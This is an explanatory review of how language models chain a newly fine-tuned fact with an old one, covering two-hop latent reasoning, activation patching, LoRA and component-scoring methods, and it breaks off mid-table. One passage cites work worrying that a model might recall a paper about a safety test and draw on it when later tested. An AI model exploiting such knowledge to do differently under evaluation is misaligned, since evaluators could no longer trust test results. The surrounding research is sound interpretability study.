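# Do Language Models Store New Facts Where They Combine Old Ones? Evidence from Comparing Models Before and After Fine-Tuning

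## The question and the concepts behind it

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text, and it learns many facts in the process. Developers often train a finished model further on new documents, which teaches it new facts. Suppose the new documents include the sentence "John Doe lives in Tokyo". This John Doe is new to the model, and the documents don't mention languages. If someone then asks what language people speak in John Doe's city and the model answers "Japanese", it has combined a fact from the new documents with one it learned in its original training.

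The example comes from *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024), which produced this behaviour in four open models of seven to nine billion parameters. The base model (the model before the extra training) can already chain two known facts at least some of the time, so it must have some mechanism for doing so. The extra training may have stored John Doe's address in that mechanism, or somewhere else in a form the mechanism can use. One way to find out is to compare the base model with the fine-tuned model (the same model after the extra training) and work out which changes matter.

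A question like the one about John Doe's city is a two-hop query. The first hop goes from the starting entity, John Doe, to the bridge entity, Tokyo, and the second goes from Tokyo to the answer entity, Japanese. If the model answers without first writing "Tokyo", researchers call this latent composition.

The new fact can supply either the first hop or the second. If the model is instead trained on "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe" and asked who is mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple, the old fact that the temple is in Tokyo supplies the first hop, and the new fact supplies the second. Feng and colleagues built a small dataset of each kind by randomly pairing twenty invented names with twenty cities. The two kinds of question need the new fact at different hops, but the training sentences look much alike, since each links a name to a city, and neither indicates which kind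 of question will come later.

Two lines of research study this behaviour under different names. One is research on knowledge editing, the practice of changing a single fact inside a trained model. When one fact changes, others that depend on it change too. If Lionel Messi joins a new team, for example, so does the league he plays in and perhaps his country of residence. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls these consequences the ripple effects of the edit. Its tests include both variants of the two-hop query. After an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model must name the professions of Prince's siblings in one test (new fact first) and the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records in another (new fact second).

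The other name is out-of-context reasoning. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, applies it to any case where a model reaches a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning, but none of that reasoning appears in its context. His example is asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. If a model immediately answers "Camilo José Cela", it has presumably worked out internally that the year was 1989. Evans acknowledges that we often can't be sure, because the model might have memorised the answer to the whole question. Using fictitious people avoids much of this problem, because no document in the original training data could have linked an invented person to the language of the city where they live.

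### Why the location of a fact matters

People who train a model on a text want to know what it will infer, including conclusions the text never states. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes models that, after fine-tuning on scattered implicit evidence in five kinds of task, could state the underlying fact without any written reasoning. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) worried that a model might be trained on a paper about a safety test and draw on it when later given the test, even though the prompt doesn't mention the paper. If models combine facts in this way, deleting a dangerous sentence from the training data won't help much when other sentences imply it. The conclusions can also be wrong. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that the correct generalisations and the hallucinations that follow fine-tuning on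 new facts come from the same mechanism, a tendency to associate concepts.

Knowledge editing gives a more practical reason to ask where models store facts. Someone who corrects a fact in a model wants its consequences to change too, and whether they do may depend on where the fact is stored. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) compares the gradients of two facts, meaning the directions in which training on each would push the model's weights. The more similar the gradients, the more likely an update to one fact is to spread to the other. The same hypothesis predicts that logically unrelated or even contradictory facts will change together if the model stores them in similar places. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, points out that researchers can correctly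 identify a mechanism, confirm it by experiment, and still fail to control the behaviour by intervening there.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 in a typical model with seven billion parameters. At each token position, the model keeps one running vector, called the residual stream.

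Each layer has two parts. Attention heads, of which a layer has many, carry information between positions: a head works out which earlier tokens are relevant to the current one and copies something from them. The MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block) handles each position by itself and transforms what it finds there. Both parts add their output to the running vector and leave the rest of it in place. If h stands for the vectors that enter a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step, the layer does this:

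h′ = h + Attention(h)

h (next layer) = h′ + MLP(h′)

The vector at any layer is the original token vector plus everything the heads and MLP blocks have added so far. The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a probability for each possible next token. Because this vector is a sum, we can ask what a particular head or block contributed to the prediction "Japanese".

As a rule of thumb, attention heads move information and MLP blocks look facts up, though Barez and colleagues put it more cautiously. For the John Doe question, an MLP block might add a representation of Tokyo to the running vector at the tokens "John Doe". A head in a later layer would then carry it to the end of the sentence, where a still later MLP block would add a representation of Japanese. Real models are messier, but in all of them, information within a single pass only moves from earlier layers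 to later ones. If the link from John Doe to Tokyo were used only in the last layer, no layer would be left to turn Tokyo into Japanese. A link from Tokyo to its new mayor could be used that late and still give the right answer.

In this report, "component" means one attention head or one MLP block at a given layer, and sometimes that head or block at a given token position. Heads and blocks apply the same weights at every position, so training can't change those weights at "Doe" without also changing them at "speak". But a researcher can measure the effect of the change at each position separately, and the two effects may be very different.

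### Fine-tuning and the weight difference

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they are stored in the matrices inside the heads and MLP blocks. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and adjusts them in small steps to make the new text more probable. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. The weight difference is the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights, and it can be computed for the whole model or for a single component. Weight grafting means either adding this difference to another model of the same shape or replacing part of one model's weights with another's.

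Full fine-tuning of large models takes a lot of computing resources, so many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. LoRA freezes a base matrix W₀ and learns a separate correction BA, where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. The model then computes with W₀ + BA. For a matrix of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA with a rank of eight, meaning that B has eight columns and A has eight rows, adjusts 65,536. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the base model, and BA is the weight difference for that matrix. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough even in GPT-3, the largest model they used.

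The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning affects any attempt to locate a new fact in a model. Hu and colleagues applied LoRA only to the attention matrices in their experiments and kept the MLP blocks frozen. A model that learns John Doe's address this way can't have stored it in an MLP block, even if it stores facts about other people there. Full fine-tuning changes nearly every component a little, so a change in one component is almost no evidence that it holds the fact.

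### Activation patching

A model's weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, but its activations, the numbers its components produce as it runs, depend on the prompt. Activation patching tests which activations matter. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should continue with "Rome". The experimenter first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of each MLP block. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, but replace the MLP output at one layer, say layer 10, with the saved one and let the rest of the computation proceed as normal. If "Paris" becomes more probable and "Rome" less so, the block at layer 10 carried information about which landmark the prompt names. Repeating this for every other layer gives a rough map of where the model carries that information.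 Because the two prompts differ only in the landmark, the map leaves out components that deal with English grammar or with the fact that a place name should come next.

Copying an activation from a run that gives the right answer into one that doesn't tests sufficiency, or whether that activation is enough to bring the answer back. Copying in the other direction tests necessity, or whether spoiling the activation destroys the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can deliver "Tokyo" to the end of the sentence, restoring one in a failing run brings the answer back, but spoiling one in a working run does no damage because the other still delivers it. If the answer needs both heads, restoring only one doesn't bring it back, but spoiling either one destroys it.

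The two runs can also use the same prompt on different models. Researchers can ask the base model and the fine-tuned model the same question about John Doe, then copy an activation from one into the other to isolate what the training added.

### Four things "the same components" can mean

The statement "the model stores new facts in the same components that it uses to chain old ones" contains at least four claims, which need different evidence.

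The loosest version of the claim is that the weight changes that matter for the new fact lie in the same range of layers, perhaps the first 24 of 32, where the base model performs the relevant hop. Supporting it requires finding where the base model performs that hop with facts it already knows, and testing whether the two-hop answer survives when only some layers keep their changes. Even a clean result would prove little, because two processes can share a layer without sharing any of the dozens of attention heads or thousands of MLP units inside it.

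A stricter version of the hypothesis is that new facts are stored in the same heads and MLP blocks that combine old ones. For example, if the MLP block at layer 14 helps the base model get from known people to their cities, then the change in that block stores John Doe's address. To test this, researchers should separately list the components the base model uses for old facts and the components whose weight changes produce the new facts. If the stricter version is true, the lists should overlap by more than chance, and putting the base weights back into only the shared components should remove the new answer but preserve the old facts. The comparison of the lists needs to allow for component size, because MLP blocks hold a large share of the weights and might rank near the top of almost any list.

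Another claim is about the components that *read* the fact, and it leaves open where the fact is stored. On this view, the components that infer "Japanese" from "Tokyo" for other Tokyo residents do the same for John Doe, and training did not need to change them. The natural experiment is to restore these components to their base weights, keep the new weights everywhere else, and check whether the model still answers "Japanese". If it does, the changes to these components were not needed. Showing that the components themselves are needed takes a further test, such as disabling them and checking whether the answer disappears.

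The most demanding claim is that the model uses the new fact in the same computation as the old ones. To get from John Doe to "Japanese", the fine-tuned model would have to represent Tokyo as an intermediate step, with the same kind of internal state in the same place as for a person it knew before fine-tuning. Alternatively, training on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" might only loosely associate John Doe with Japan, making "Japanese" more likely in any sentence about him without the model looking up the city's language. Weight comparisons have trouble distinguishing these explanations, because the same MLP block could produce either the loose association or a proper link to Tokyo. Activation patching does better. It copies the internal state that represents the city in a question about a known resident of Paris into the corresponding place in the John Doe run. If the model uses the same computation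 for both people, the answer should switch to "French", and copying John Doe's state into the question about the Parisian should produce "Japanese".

If individual components overlap, so do their layers, but otherwise each claim implies little about the others. A mixture is quite possible. When John Doe's address is the first hop, the components that do first hops may change to store it, while those that do second hops read it without changing. "The same components" would then refer to changed components at one hop and unchanged ones at the other.

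### Recalling a fact and using it

After fine-tuning, a researcher can test recall by checking whether the model continues "John Doe lives in" with "Tokyo". Asking what language people speak in John Doe's city tests whether the model can use the fact, which it may fail to do even if it recalls the fact well. To use the fact, the model must retrieve it from a differently worded prompt, early enough for later layers to work on it, and must also know that people in Tokyo speak Japanese. If the model answers wrongly, any of these requirements could be the one it failed to meet.

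Cohen and colleagues found this gap when they tested three editing methods on five language models, using a benchmark of about 5,000 edits. The methods were good at changing the fact itself but often failed to change what follows from it. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that edited models struggled most with two-hop questions and that results get worse as the number of steps increases. Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap with fine-tuning. They trained models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German, and then tested whether the models would reply in German when playing Pangolin. With the plain descriptions, accuracy was around zero. After they added 300 paraphrases of each description, models succeeded when the prompt named the chatbot, but only partly when it named the company behind it, which required a second new fact about who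 makes Pangolin. This is a harder test than the John Doe example, where one of the two facts is old.

How large the gap looks depends on the measure, and two are common in this research. Exact match is the share of questions for which the model generates exactly the correct answer. Mean rank is the correct answer's average position, over all questions, when a fixed set of options is sorted from most to least probable according to the model. Positions are counted from 0, and a lower mean rank is better. Here is an invented example with five people and five possible languages.

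| Person | City in training | Correct answer | Rank among the five | What the model generates | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Doe | Tokyo | Japanese | 0 | "Japanese" | yes |
| Ann Roe | Paris | French | 0 | "many languages" | no |
| Max Poe | Cairo | Arabic | 1 | "French" | no |
| Eva Loe | Lisbon | Portuguese | 1 | "French" | no |
| Ian Coe | Moscow | Russian | 3 | "French" | no |

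The mean rank is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 3) / 5 = 1.0. Random guessing among five options would average 2.0, so the model seems to have learned something from the new facts. Exact match is 1 in 5, or 20%, which looks close to failure. Ann Roe's row explains part of the difference between the two measures, because the model ranks "French" first among the five languages but ranks a phrase from outside the list above it.

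Mean rank also doesn't show how often the model ranks the right language first. Ranks of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 average 1.0, and so do ranks of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 4, although the model ranks the right language first (rank 0) three times in the second set and never in the first. The number of options matters too. A mean rank of 1.0 is a far weaker result among five options than among the twenty in Feng and colleagues' two-hop tests, where guessing averages 9.5.

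Either measure must also be taken on the base model, which should do no better than chance on people who weren't in its training data. If the invented resident of Tokyo had a Japanese-sounding name, the base model might favour "Japanese" even before training on the new fact, and researchers could wrongly attribute that answer to the training. Feng and colleagues paired names with cities at random, which guards against most of this problem.

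## How base models chain two facts they already know

We can only tell whether a new fact is stored in the components a model uses to chain old facts if we know where those components are. They are usually described as working in sequence, as in the earlier John Doe example. For the query "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the model recalls the bridge entity, John Lennon, in the early or middle layers at the token "Imagine", and later layers produce the answer entity, Yoko Ono, at the last token, "is".

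If this account is right, we know roughly which layers need access to a new fact for each hop. But the evidence comes from a few experiments with open models, and researchers have since disputed parts of the account.

### Signs of two hops

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for both hops in three sizes of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They wrote 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They checked whether the model's internal state changed as expected if it were chaining facts, and did not score its answers.

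For the first hop, they took the running vector at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" and converted it into next-token probabilities, which the model itself does only after the last layer. Researchers call this technique the logit lens. The entity recall score at layer l is then

recall(l) = log p_l("Stevie")

with p_l standing for the probabilities at that layer and "Stevie" for the first token of the bridge entity's name. Next they changed the prompt so that it no longer described Stevie Wonder, for instance by putting "Thriller" in place of "Superstition", and compared the two scores. A model that ignored the description would score higher on the original prompt half the time. The smallest model, with seven billion parameters, did so 71% of the time at its best layer, and the largest, with 70 billion, 78%. When they changed the relation instead ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"),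 the figures were 63% and 76%.

The second hop is harder to observe. If the model uses its representation of Stevie Wonder to find his mother, then strengthening that representation should bring its output closer to what it gives for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Yang and colleagues measured the closeness with a consistency score:

consistency = −½ [H(p₁, p₂) + H(p₂, p₁)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the output probabilities for the one-hop and two-hop prompts, and H is the cross-entropy, which is low when one distribution predicts the other well. The researchers calculated how the consistency score would change if they slightly moved the running vector in the direction that raises the recall score fastest. Consistency rose for 64% of prompts at the best layer of the smallest model and 61% in the largest, compared with 50% in a model with random weights. Larger models were therefore better at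 the first hop but no better at the second.

In the smallest model, 46% of prompts showed both signs at once, compared with the 25% expected by chance. This is weak evidence of chaining, because two independent signs with the same separate rates would occur together about as often (0.71 × 0.64 ≈ 0.45). On average, a prompt that showed the first hop was hardly more likely than any other to show the second. But results varied widely by prompt type. For 12 of the 52 types, more than 64% of prompts in the largest model showed both signs. Prompts that ask for the anthem of the country led by a particular president exceeded 64% in all three models.

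### Where each hop happens

These measurements don't locate the first hop very well. In the smallest Llama 2 model, the signal peaked in the last of 32 layers with one way of changing the prompt and around layer 20 with the other. This may be partly because the logit lens treats every vector as if it were the final output, so it can miss information that early layers hold in a different form.

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) used Patchscopes, a method in which a model translates one of its own vectors into text. The experimenter saves the running vector at "Imagine" after some layer, then runs the model on a second prompt. This prompt lists several names, each with a short description, and ends with the placeholder "x". The experimenter replaces the vector at "x" with the saved one. If the model then writes about John Lennon, the saved vector encoded him.

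They built 82,020 queries from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested six models. To exclude lucky guesses, they dropped any query that a model could answer without the starting entity ("The spouse of the performer is") or without the relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"). For each model they made two sets of 172 to 656 queries each, one where the model answered both the full query and the first hop correctly, and one where it knew both facts separately but failed to chain them. The table gives the results for the first set, and its last column gives the share of the second set that they could repair with a method explained below.

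| Model | Layers | Bridge entity found at starting entity (mean first layer) | Answer found at last token (mean first layer) | Failures repaired, patching at starting entity / last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56% (8.9) | 73% (16.2) | 41% / 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 49% (7.7) | 71% (16.9) | 32% / 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 46% (8.9) | 74% (13.5) | 39% / 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 63% (27.1) | 86% (30.7) | 57% / 58% |
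| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75% (5.4) | 80% (14.1) | 66% / 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73% (5.0) | 77% (13.5) | 63% / 62% |

In every model, the bridge entity appeared at the starting entity before the answer appeared at the last token, although the gap in Llama 3 70B was less than four of its 80 layers. To test whether information passes from the first position to the second, Biran and colleagues blocked attention between them in windows of seven layers. This test and two others together detected the transfer in 78% to 97% of correctly answered queries, mostly in the middle layers. In all six models, MLP blocks promoted the final answer at the last token more often than attention heads did. Other researchers trained a small transformer from scratch on invented two-hop facts, and it developed a similar circuit.

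The figures are less solid than they look in the table, because the test was lenient. For each layer's vector, Biran and colleagues tried every possible layer of the second prompt and sampled three continuations each time, and a single mention of John Lennon counted as finding the bridge entity. Even so, they didn't find the bridge entity at the starting entity in 25% to 54% of the queries that the models answered correctly. They often found it at the last token, but in three of the models it appeared there later on average than the answer. This fits poorly with an account in which the bridge entity appears before the answer, though it doesn't contradict that account, since the averages cover different queries.

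### Failures and back-patching

Biran and colleagues suspected that models sometimes fail to chain two stored facts because the first hop finishes too late. In these cases, by the time the model has retrieved John Lennon, the vector has already passed the layers that store the fact about his spouse, and the remaining layers may not contain that fact.

They tested this with back-patching. They saved the running vector from a later layer, reran the same prompt, and inserted the vector at the same position in an earlier layer, so it passed through the layers in between a second time. This repaired 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position.

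That is the best case, because a query counted as repaired if any combination of layers gave the right answer, and a 32-layer model offers 496 combinations. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't practical as it stands, since nobody knows in advance which layers to choose. The timing supports their explanation only in part. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 12 in failed queries and layer 9 in successful ones, and Llama 3 70B and Pythia 12B had smaller delays. In the other three models, the difference was half a layer or less, and in two of those the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in failed queries. Lateness also can't explain every failure. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that higher layers often don't use the bridge entity even when the model has retrieved it correctly.

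Still, if the explanation is even partly right, a model may need the same fact in two places. Having "People in Tokyo speak Japanese" in an early layer is enough to answer a question that mentions Tokyo by name. To use that fact as the second hop in a question about John Doe, the model needs it to be available in a later layer too. Fine-tuning on a single sentence might put the fact in only one of these places, and a test of plain recall wouldn't reveal that.

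### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

If the hops happen strictly in order, the answer should never appear before the bridge entity it depends on. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion* with GPT-J (six billion parameters) and Llama 3 8B, using two-, three- and four-hop questions from the MQuAKE benchmark. They applied Patchscopes to the questions that the models answered correctly, in the same way as Biran and colleagues.

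On the four-hop questions, the entities in Llama 3 did not appear in the expected order. The final answer first appeared at the last token around layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity did not appear at the starting entity until layer 5.6. On two-hop questions the averages were in the expected order, with the bridge entity at layer 4.6 and the answer at layer 10.1, and Liu and colleagues write that they see no inversion there. They also counted how often the answer came strictly first among the Llama 3 questions for which Patchscopes revealed both entities, and that count is less reassuring.

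| Hops in the question | Questions counted | Answer appeared before the first bridge entity |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 258 | 37% |
| Three | 185 | 46% |
| Four | 116 | 70% |

The first row is the one relevant to John Doe. More than a third of the two-hop questions ran in the "wrong" order, which the average did not show.

This evidence calls for caution, partly because Patchscopes is noisy in the earliest layers, where the model may write the name of a well-known country or city that happens to be the answer. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis after discarding the 90% of outputs that least resembled the question. The four-hop inversion in Llama 3 remained, but under one version of the filter it shrank to less than a fifth of a layer. GPT-J never showed the inversion in the four-hop averages, where the first bridge entity appeared around layer 5 and the final answer after layer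 9. Even when Patchscopes can read an answer from a vector, the model may not use that answer.

Their alternative is that the early MLP blocks recall many things that the context suggests, including plausible answers, without waiting for the bridge entity. Attention heads in deeper layers then pick out what is relevant. Several routes to the answer run side by side, and for a two-hop query their formula comes to roughly this:

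P(answer) ≈ P(chain) × P(bridge | start) × P(answer | bridge) + P(direct) × P(answer | direct) + other routes

P(chain) and P(direct) are the weights the model gives each route for that query. The sequential account is the special case in which P(chain) is close to 1.

To see which positions matter, Liu and colleagues ran the model once with random noise in the starting entity's embedding, copied individual activations from this noisy run into a normal one, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, replacing early-layer activations at the last few tokens lowered the probability more than replacing them at the starting entity. In Llama 3 8B, the reverse was true. GPT-J, the weaker model, therefore seems to rely more on the direct route.

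Liu and colleagues also reinterpret back-patching. They argue that the vector copied back from a later layer strengthens an early guess at the answer rather than giving the model more layers for a second hop. The published results fit either interpretation, but the two differ on where a new fact must be stored to be useful. If Biran and colleagues are right, the model can use the name of Tokyo's new mayor as a second hop only if it is stored in the later layers. If Liu and colleagues are right, a name stored in an early layer could also help, as long as the wording of the question is enough to retrieve it.

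### Two ways of answering in one model

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, asked whether models take an intermediate step at all. They wrote 18 tasks in which the model has to apply one function and then another. Some were factual (from a film to its director to the director's year of birth), some linguistic (from a word to its opposite to the Spanish for that opposite) and some arithmetic. Each prompt gave ten input-output examples and then a new input, with no description of the task. Most of the analysis covers Llama 3 3B and includes only queries where the model got both the individual hops and the combination right.

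The researchers used the logit lens to record the highest rank the intermediate item reached among the model's predictions. They scored this as the reciprocal rank, which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second, 0.33 for third and so on. When the task was to give the Spanish for the opposite of "bogus", "authentic" surfaced in the middle layers before "auténtico". When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the year emerged with no trace of the director. Even similar tasks could leave different traces, as adding 10 and doubling did compared with adding 100 and doubling. The score was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5 for 82% of queries, so the intermediate item was mostly either clearly visible or nearly absent. Tasks with a visible intermediate step were only slightly more likely to have high accuracy (r² = 0.22), so the direct route evidently works too and isn't just a failed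 attempt at chaining.

A missing trace is weak evidence, since the logit lens can miss things. Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the analysis with a version of Patchscopes and got similar patterns. They also took the vector where the intermediate item was strongest from a run with a different word and a different target language, and inserted it into the original run. In the translation tasks, the score of the original answer fell by 0.95 on average, and the score of the answer for the *other* word, in the original language, rose by 0.20, so the intermediate step did affect the model's answer. The effects were smaller in the tasks about products and the companies that make them. Within those tasks, they were larger for queries with a visible intermediate step than for those without one.

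The model's route seems to depend on what it learned in pretraining. The model tends to take the direct route when a single fixed shift moves a task's input vectors close to its output vectors. How well such a shift fits accounted for 65% of the variation between the 12 tasks with enough correct answers to analyse, but only 30% with the Patchscopes measure.

Prompt wording may explain part of the disagreement with the earlier work. Khandelwal and Pavlick left out phrases such as "the singer of" because they suspected that these encourage a model to chain facts. Yang and colleagues and Biran and colleagues used them throughout. A question about the language of John Doe's city mentions the city, so it is closer to those two groups' prompts. But the direct route is a problem for new facts. A model can learn to go straight from a film to a year because its training data connected the two in many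 places, whereas no text connected John Doe with Japanese. If the model answers questions about well-known residents of Tokyo directly, it may have no chain that could use his address.

### How often base models succeed

Even models that have a mechanism for chaining two facts don't do it reliably. The *compositionality gap* is the share of queries that a model gets wrong even though it gets each hop right separately. Across four representative tasks, Khandelwal and Pavlick measured a gap of 72% in Llama 3 with one billion parameters and 39% in the version with 405 billion. In OLMo 2, the gap fell from 74% at one billion parameters to 49% at 32 billion. The improvement shrinks as models grow, and Khandelwal and Pavlick found none between the Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. The gap narrowed faster with size when the prompt also described the task.

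Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from 64 training runs, using models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and one to two trillion training tokens. In his test, the prompt gives three people's birth years, such as "Ann was born in 1987", then says that each of three more people was born in the same year as one of the first three. The model must give the birth year of one of these last three people. Guessing among the three years is right 33.3% of the time. Nearly every model scored within five percentage points of that, although all of them scored at least 99% when the prompt stated the year directly. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did better, at about 50%, and they lost most of that advantage when he mixed in 500 tokens of unrelated text.

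All the facts in this test are in the prompt, so the models don't have to recall anything from their weights. The test therefore measures only the ability to chain facts, and the results suggest that this ability develops late in general pretraining. It doesn't measure how well the same models would chain facts they had memorised, as the John Doe experiments require.

Frontier models do much better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (CoT, or chain of thought, is written reasoning), Greenblatt (2026) asked questions such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died, and accepted only an immediate answer. He chose the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right.

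| Model | Two-hop | Two-hop with filler | Three-hop | Three-hop with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

The filler was a count from 1 to 300 after the question, which adds no information but gives the model more token positions for computation. Greenblatt couldn't switch off Gemini's written reasoning, so he had to suppress it indirectly. He puts the chance that this seriously inflated its scores at a bit under 10%. Missing knowledge doesn't explain the failures, because Claude Opus 4.5 recalled 99.7% of the individual facts and still did worse than Opus 4 on the chained questions. When he put lookup tables for each hop into the prompt and repeated them along with the problem, Opus 4.5 chained two and three hops perfectly, so the failure that Allen-Zhu found doesn't extend to larger, fully trained models.

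The newest measurements are higher again. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can manage roughly four to five hops without written reasoning, even when some of the facts are fairly rare, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, manages two to three. The post tentatively attributes this to looping. The model may send vectors through the same layers more than once, as back-patching does by hand, which would give it several chances to retrieve facts from early layers. Models have also improved at other tasks without written reasoning. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Redwood Research tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks under this condition. The latest models succeeded half the time on questions that take a person about three minutes, and that length has doubled roughly every year since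 2019.

The detailed maps, however, all come from open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't examine the weights of Gemini or GPT-6 Astra, and a model that loops may not divide its work between early and late layers the same way.

### Which components "already compose"?

The components that a base model uses for chaining depend on the model, the topic and wording of the query, and the hop being studied, so it is difficult to draw up a single list of them.

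Suppose a researcher wants such a list for people and the languages of their cities, and tests the model on 100 well-known people. For 60 of them, the model goes through the city to reach the language, and for the other 40 it goes straight from the name to the language. The researcher disables each component in turn and averages the damage over all 100. An attention head that carries the city to the last token then looks only 60% as important as it is for the 60 people whose answers depend on it. An MLP block that links famous names directly to languages also makes the list, though it has nothing to do with chaining. If fine-tuning then changes that MLP block, the overlap with the list looks like evidence that John Doe's address joined the existing chain, even though it may not have.

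A better comparison would start with known people whose queries have the same wording as the one about John Doe, and keep only those for whom activation patching shows that the city affects the answer. The researcher would also list the first-hop and second-hop components separately, using the same model they later fine-tune. Without these precautions, a lack of overlap is just as hard to interpret, because fine-tuning may have stored the address elsewhere, or the researcher may have made the list from people whose language the model never infers from their city.

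## Scoring components by how their weights changed

One way to find the components that chain facts is to locate them in a base model, using facts about well-known people, and then check whether fine-tuning changed them. Feng and colleagues instead fine-tuned a model on new facts first, then scored every component by how much it helped with two-hop queries about those facts.

Since full fine-tuning changes nearly every component, the scores measure effects on the answer rather than the size of the change.

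Feng and colleagues describe the two-hop problem as one of coordination. Training on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" writes the fact into the weights before anyone has asked about languages. When the question comes, other parts of the model have to get the fact back out and turn it into "Japanese". Feng and colleagues call the parts that do this *extractive structures*, and they distinguish three roles:

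- **Informative** components hold the new fact as a change in their weights.
- **Upstream** components turn the prompt into an input that makes the informative components produce the fact.
- **Downstream** components turn the retrieved fact into the answer.

In the John Doe example, an early attention head that joins "John" and "Doe" into one name would be upstream. An MLP block that maps the name to Tokyo would be informative, and a later block that maps Tokyo to Japanese would be downstream. A component can have more than one of these roles.

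### A score for each role

A component C receives an input z_C and uses its weights W_C to produce an output y_C = f_C(z_C, W_C). Plain letters refer to the base model and letters with a prime (′) to the fine-tuned one. The reward R is the log probability that the model assigns to the first token of the correct answer, here "Japanese". The first token is enough to identify the answer because each possible answer in these datasets starts with a different token. R[a ← b] is the reward after replacing a with b in the base model.

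The informative score is the gain from giving the base model the new weights of one component and nothing else:

informative(C) = R[W_C ← W′_C] − R

This is a weight graft of a single component. If replacing only the base model's layer 14 MLP block with the fine-tuned one makes the model more likely to answer "Japanese", then that block's weight change contains useful information about John Doe.

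For the downstream score, the component keeps its old weights but works on the input it would receive in the fine-tuned model:

downstream(C) = R[y_C ← f_C(z′_C, W_C)] − R

Suppose the vector reaching a late MLP block in the fine-tuned model encodes Tokyo. The experimenter feeds this vector to the same block in the original model and passes the output to that model's later layers. If "Japanese" becomes more likely, the block could already use Tokyo before fine-tuning. The residual stream also carries the vector around the block, but the experimenter leaves that path unchanged, so any change in the prediction comes from the block's output.

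The upstream score takes two steps. First, the importance of a component is the reward that the model loses when the experimenter replaces the component's output with ȳ_C, its average output over the whole dataset. This removes whatever the component contributes to this prompt in particular. The upstream score is the component's importance when all later layers have their new weights, minus its importance when they have their old ones:

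upstream(C) = (R[W_late ← W′_late] − R[W_late ← W′_late, y_C ← ȳ_C]) − (R − R[y_C ← ȳ_C])

A head that helps with English grammar should matter about as much before fine-tuning as after, so the subtraction removes it. The subtraction keeps a head that passes the name "John Doe" to a block that learned his address during fine-tuning, because that head matters more than before.

### A chain small enough to check by hand

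In a simple example, a network has two components in a row, each of which multiplies its input by a single weight. With input x = 1, the output is w₂·w₁·x. The reward is the output itself, and the average output used in the upstream score is 0.

Suppose fine-tuning raises w₁ from 0.1 to 1 while w₂ stays at 1, so the output rises from 0.1 to 1. Putting the new w₁ into the old network produces the whole gain, so component 1 has an informative score of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Component 2 hasn't changed, so its informative score is 0. But its input has risen from 0.1 to 1, and its old weight passes on the full increase, so its downstream score is 0.9. The scores would follow this pattern when John Doe's address is the first hop if the model already had everything it needed for the second hop.

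Now suppose w₁ stays at 1 and w₂ rises from 0.1 to 1. Component 2 has an informative score of 0.9. Removing component 1's output lowers the final output by 1 under the new w₂ and by only 0.1 under the old one, so component 1 has an upstream score of 0.9. This case resembles the question about the mayor of the city with the Senso-ji temple, where the model already knows the first hop and has just learned the second.

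The method runs into trouble when both weights rise from 0.1 to 1.

| Weights | Output | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
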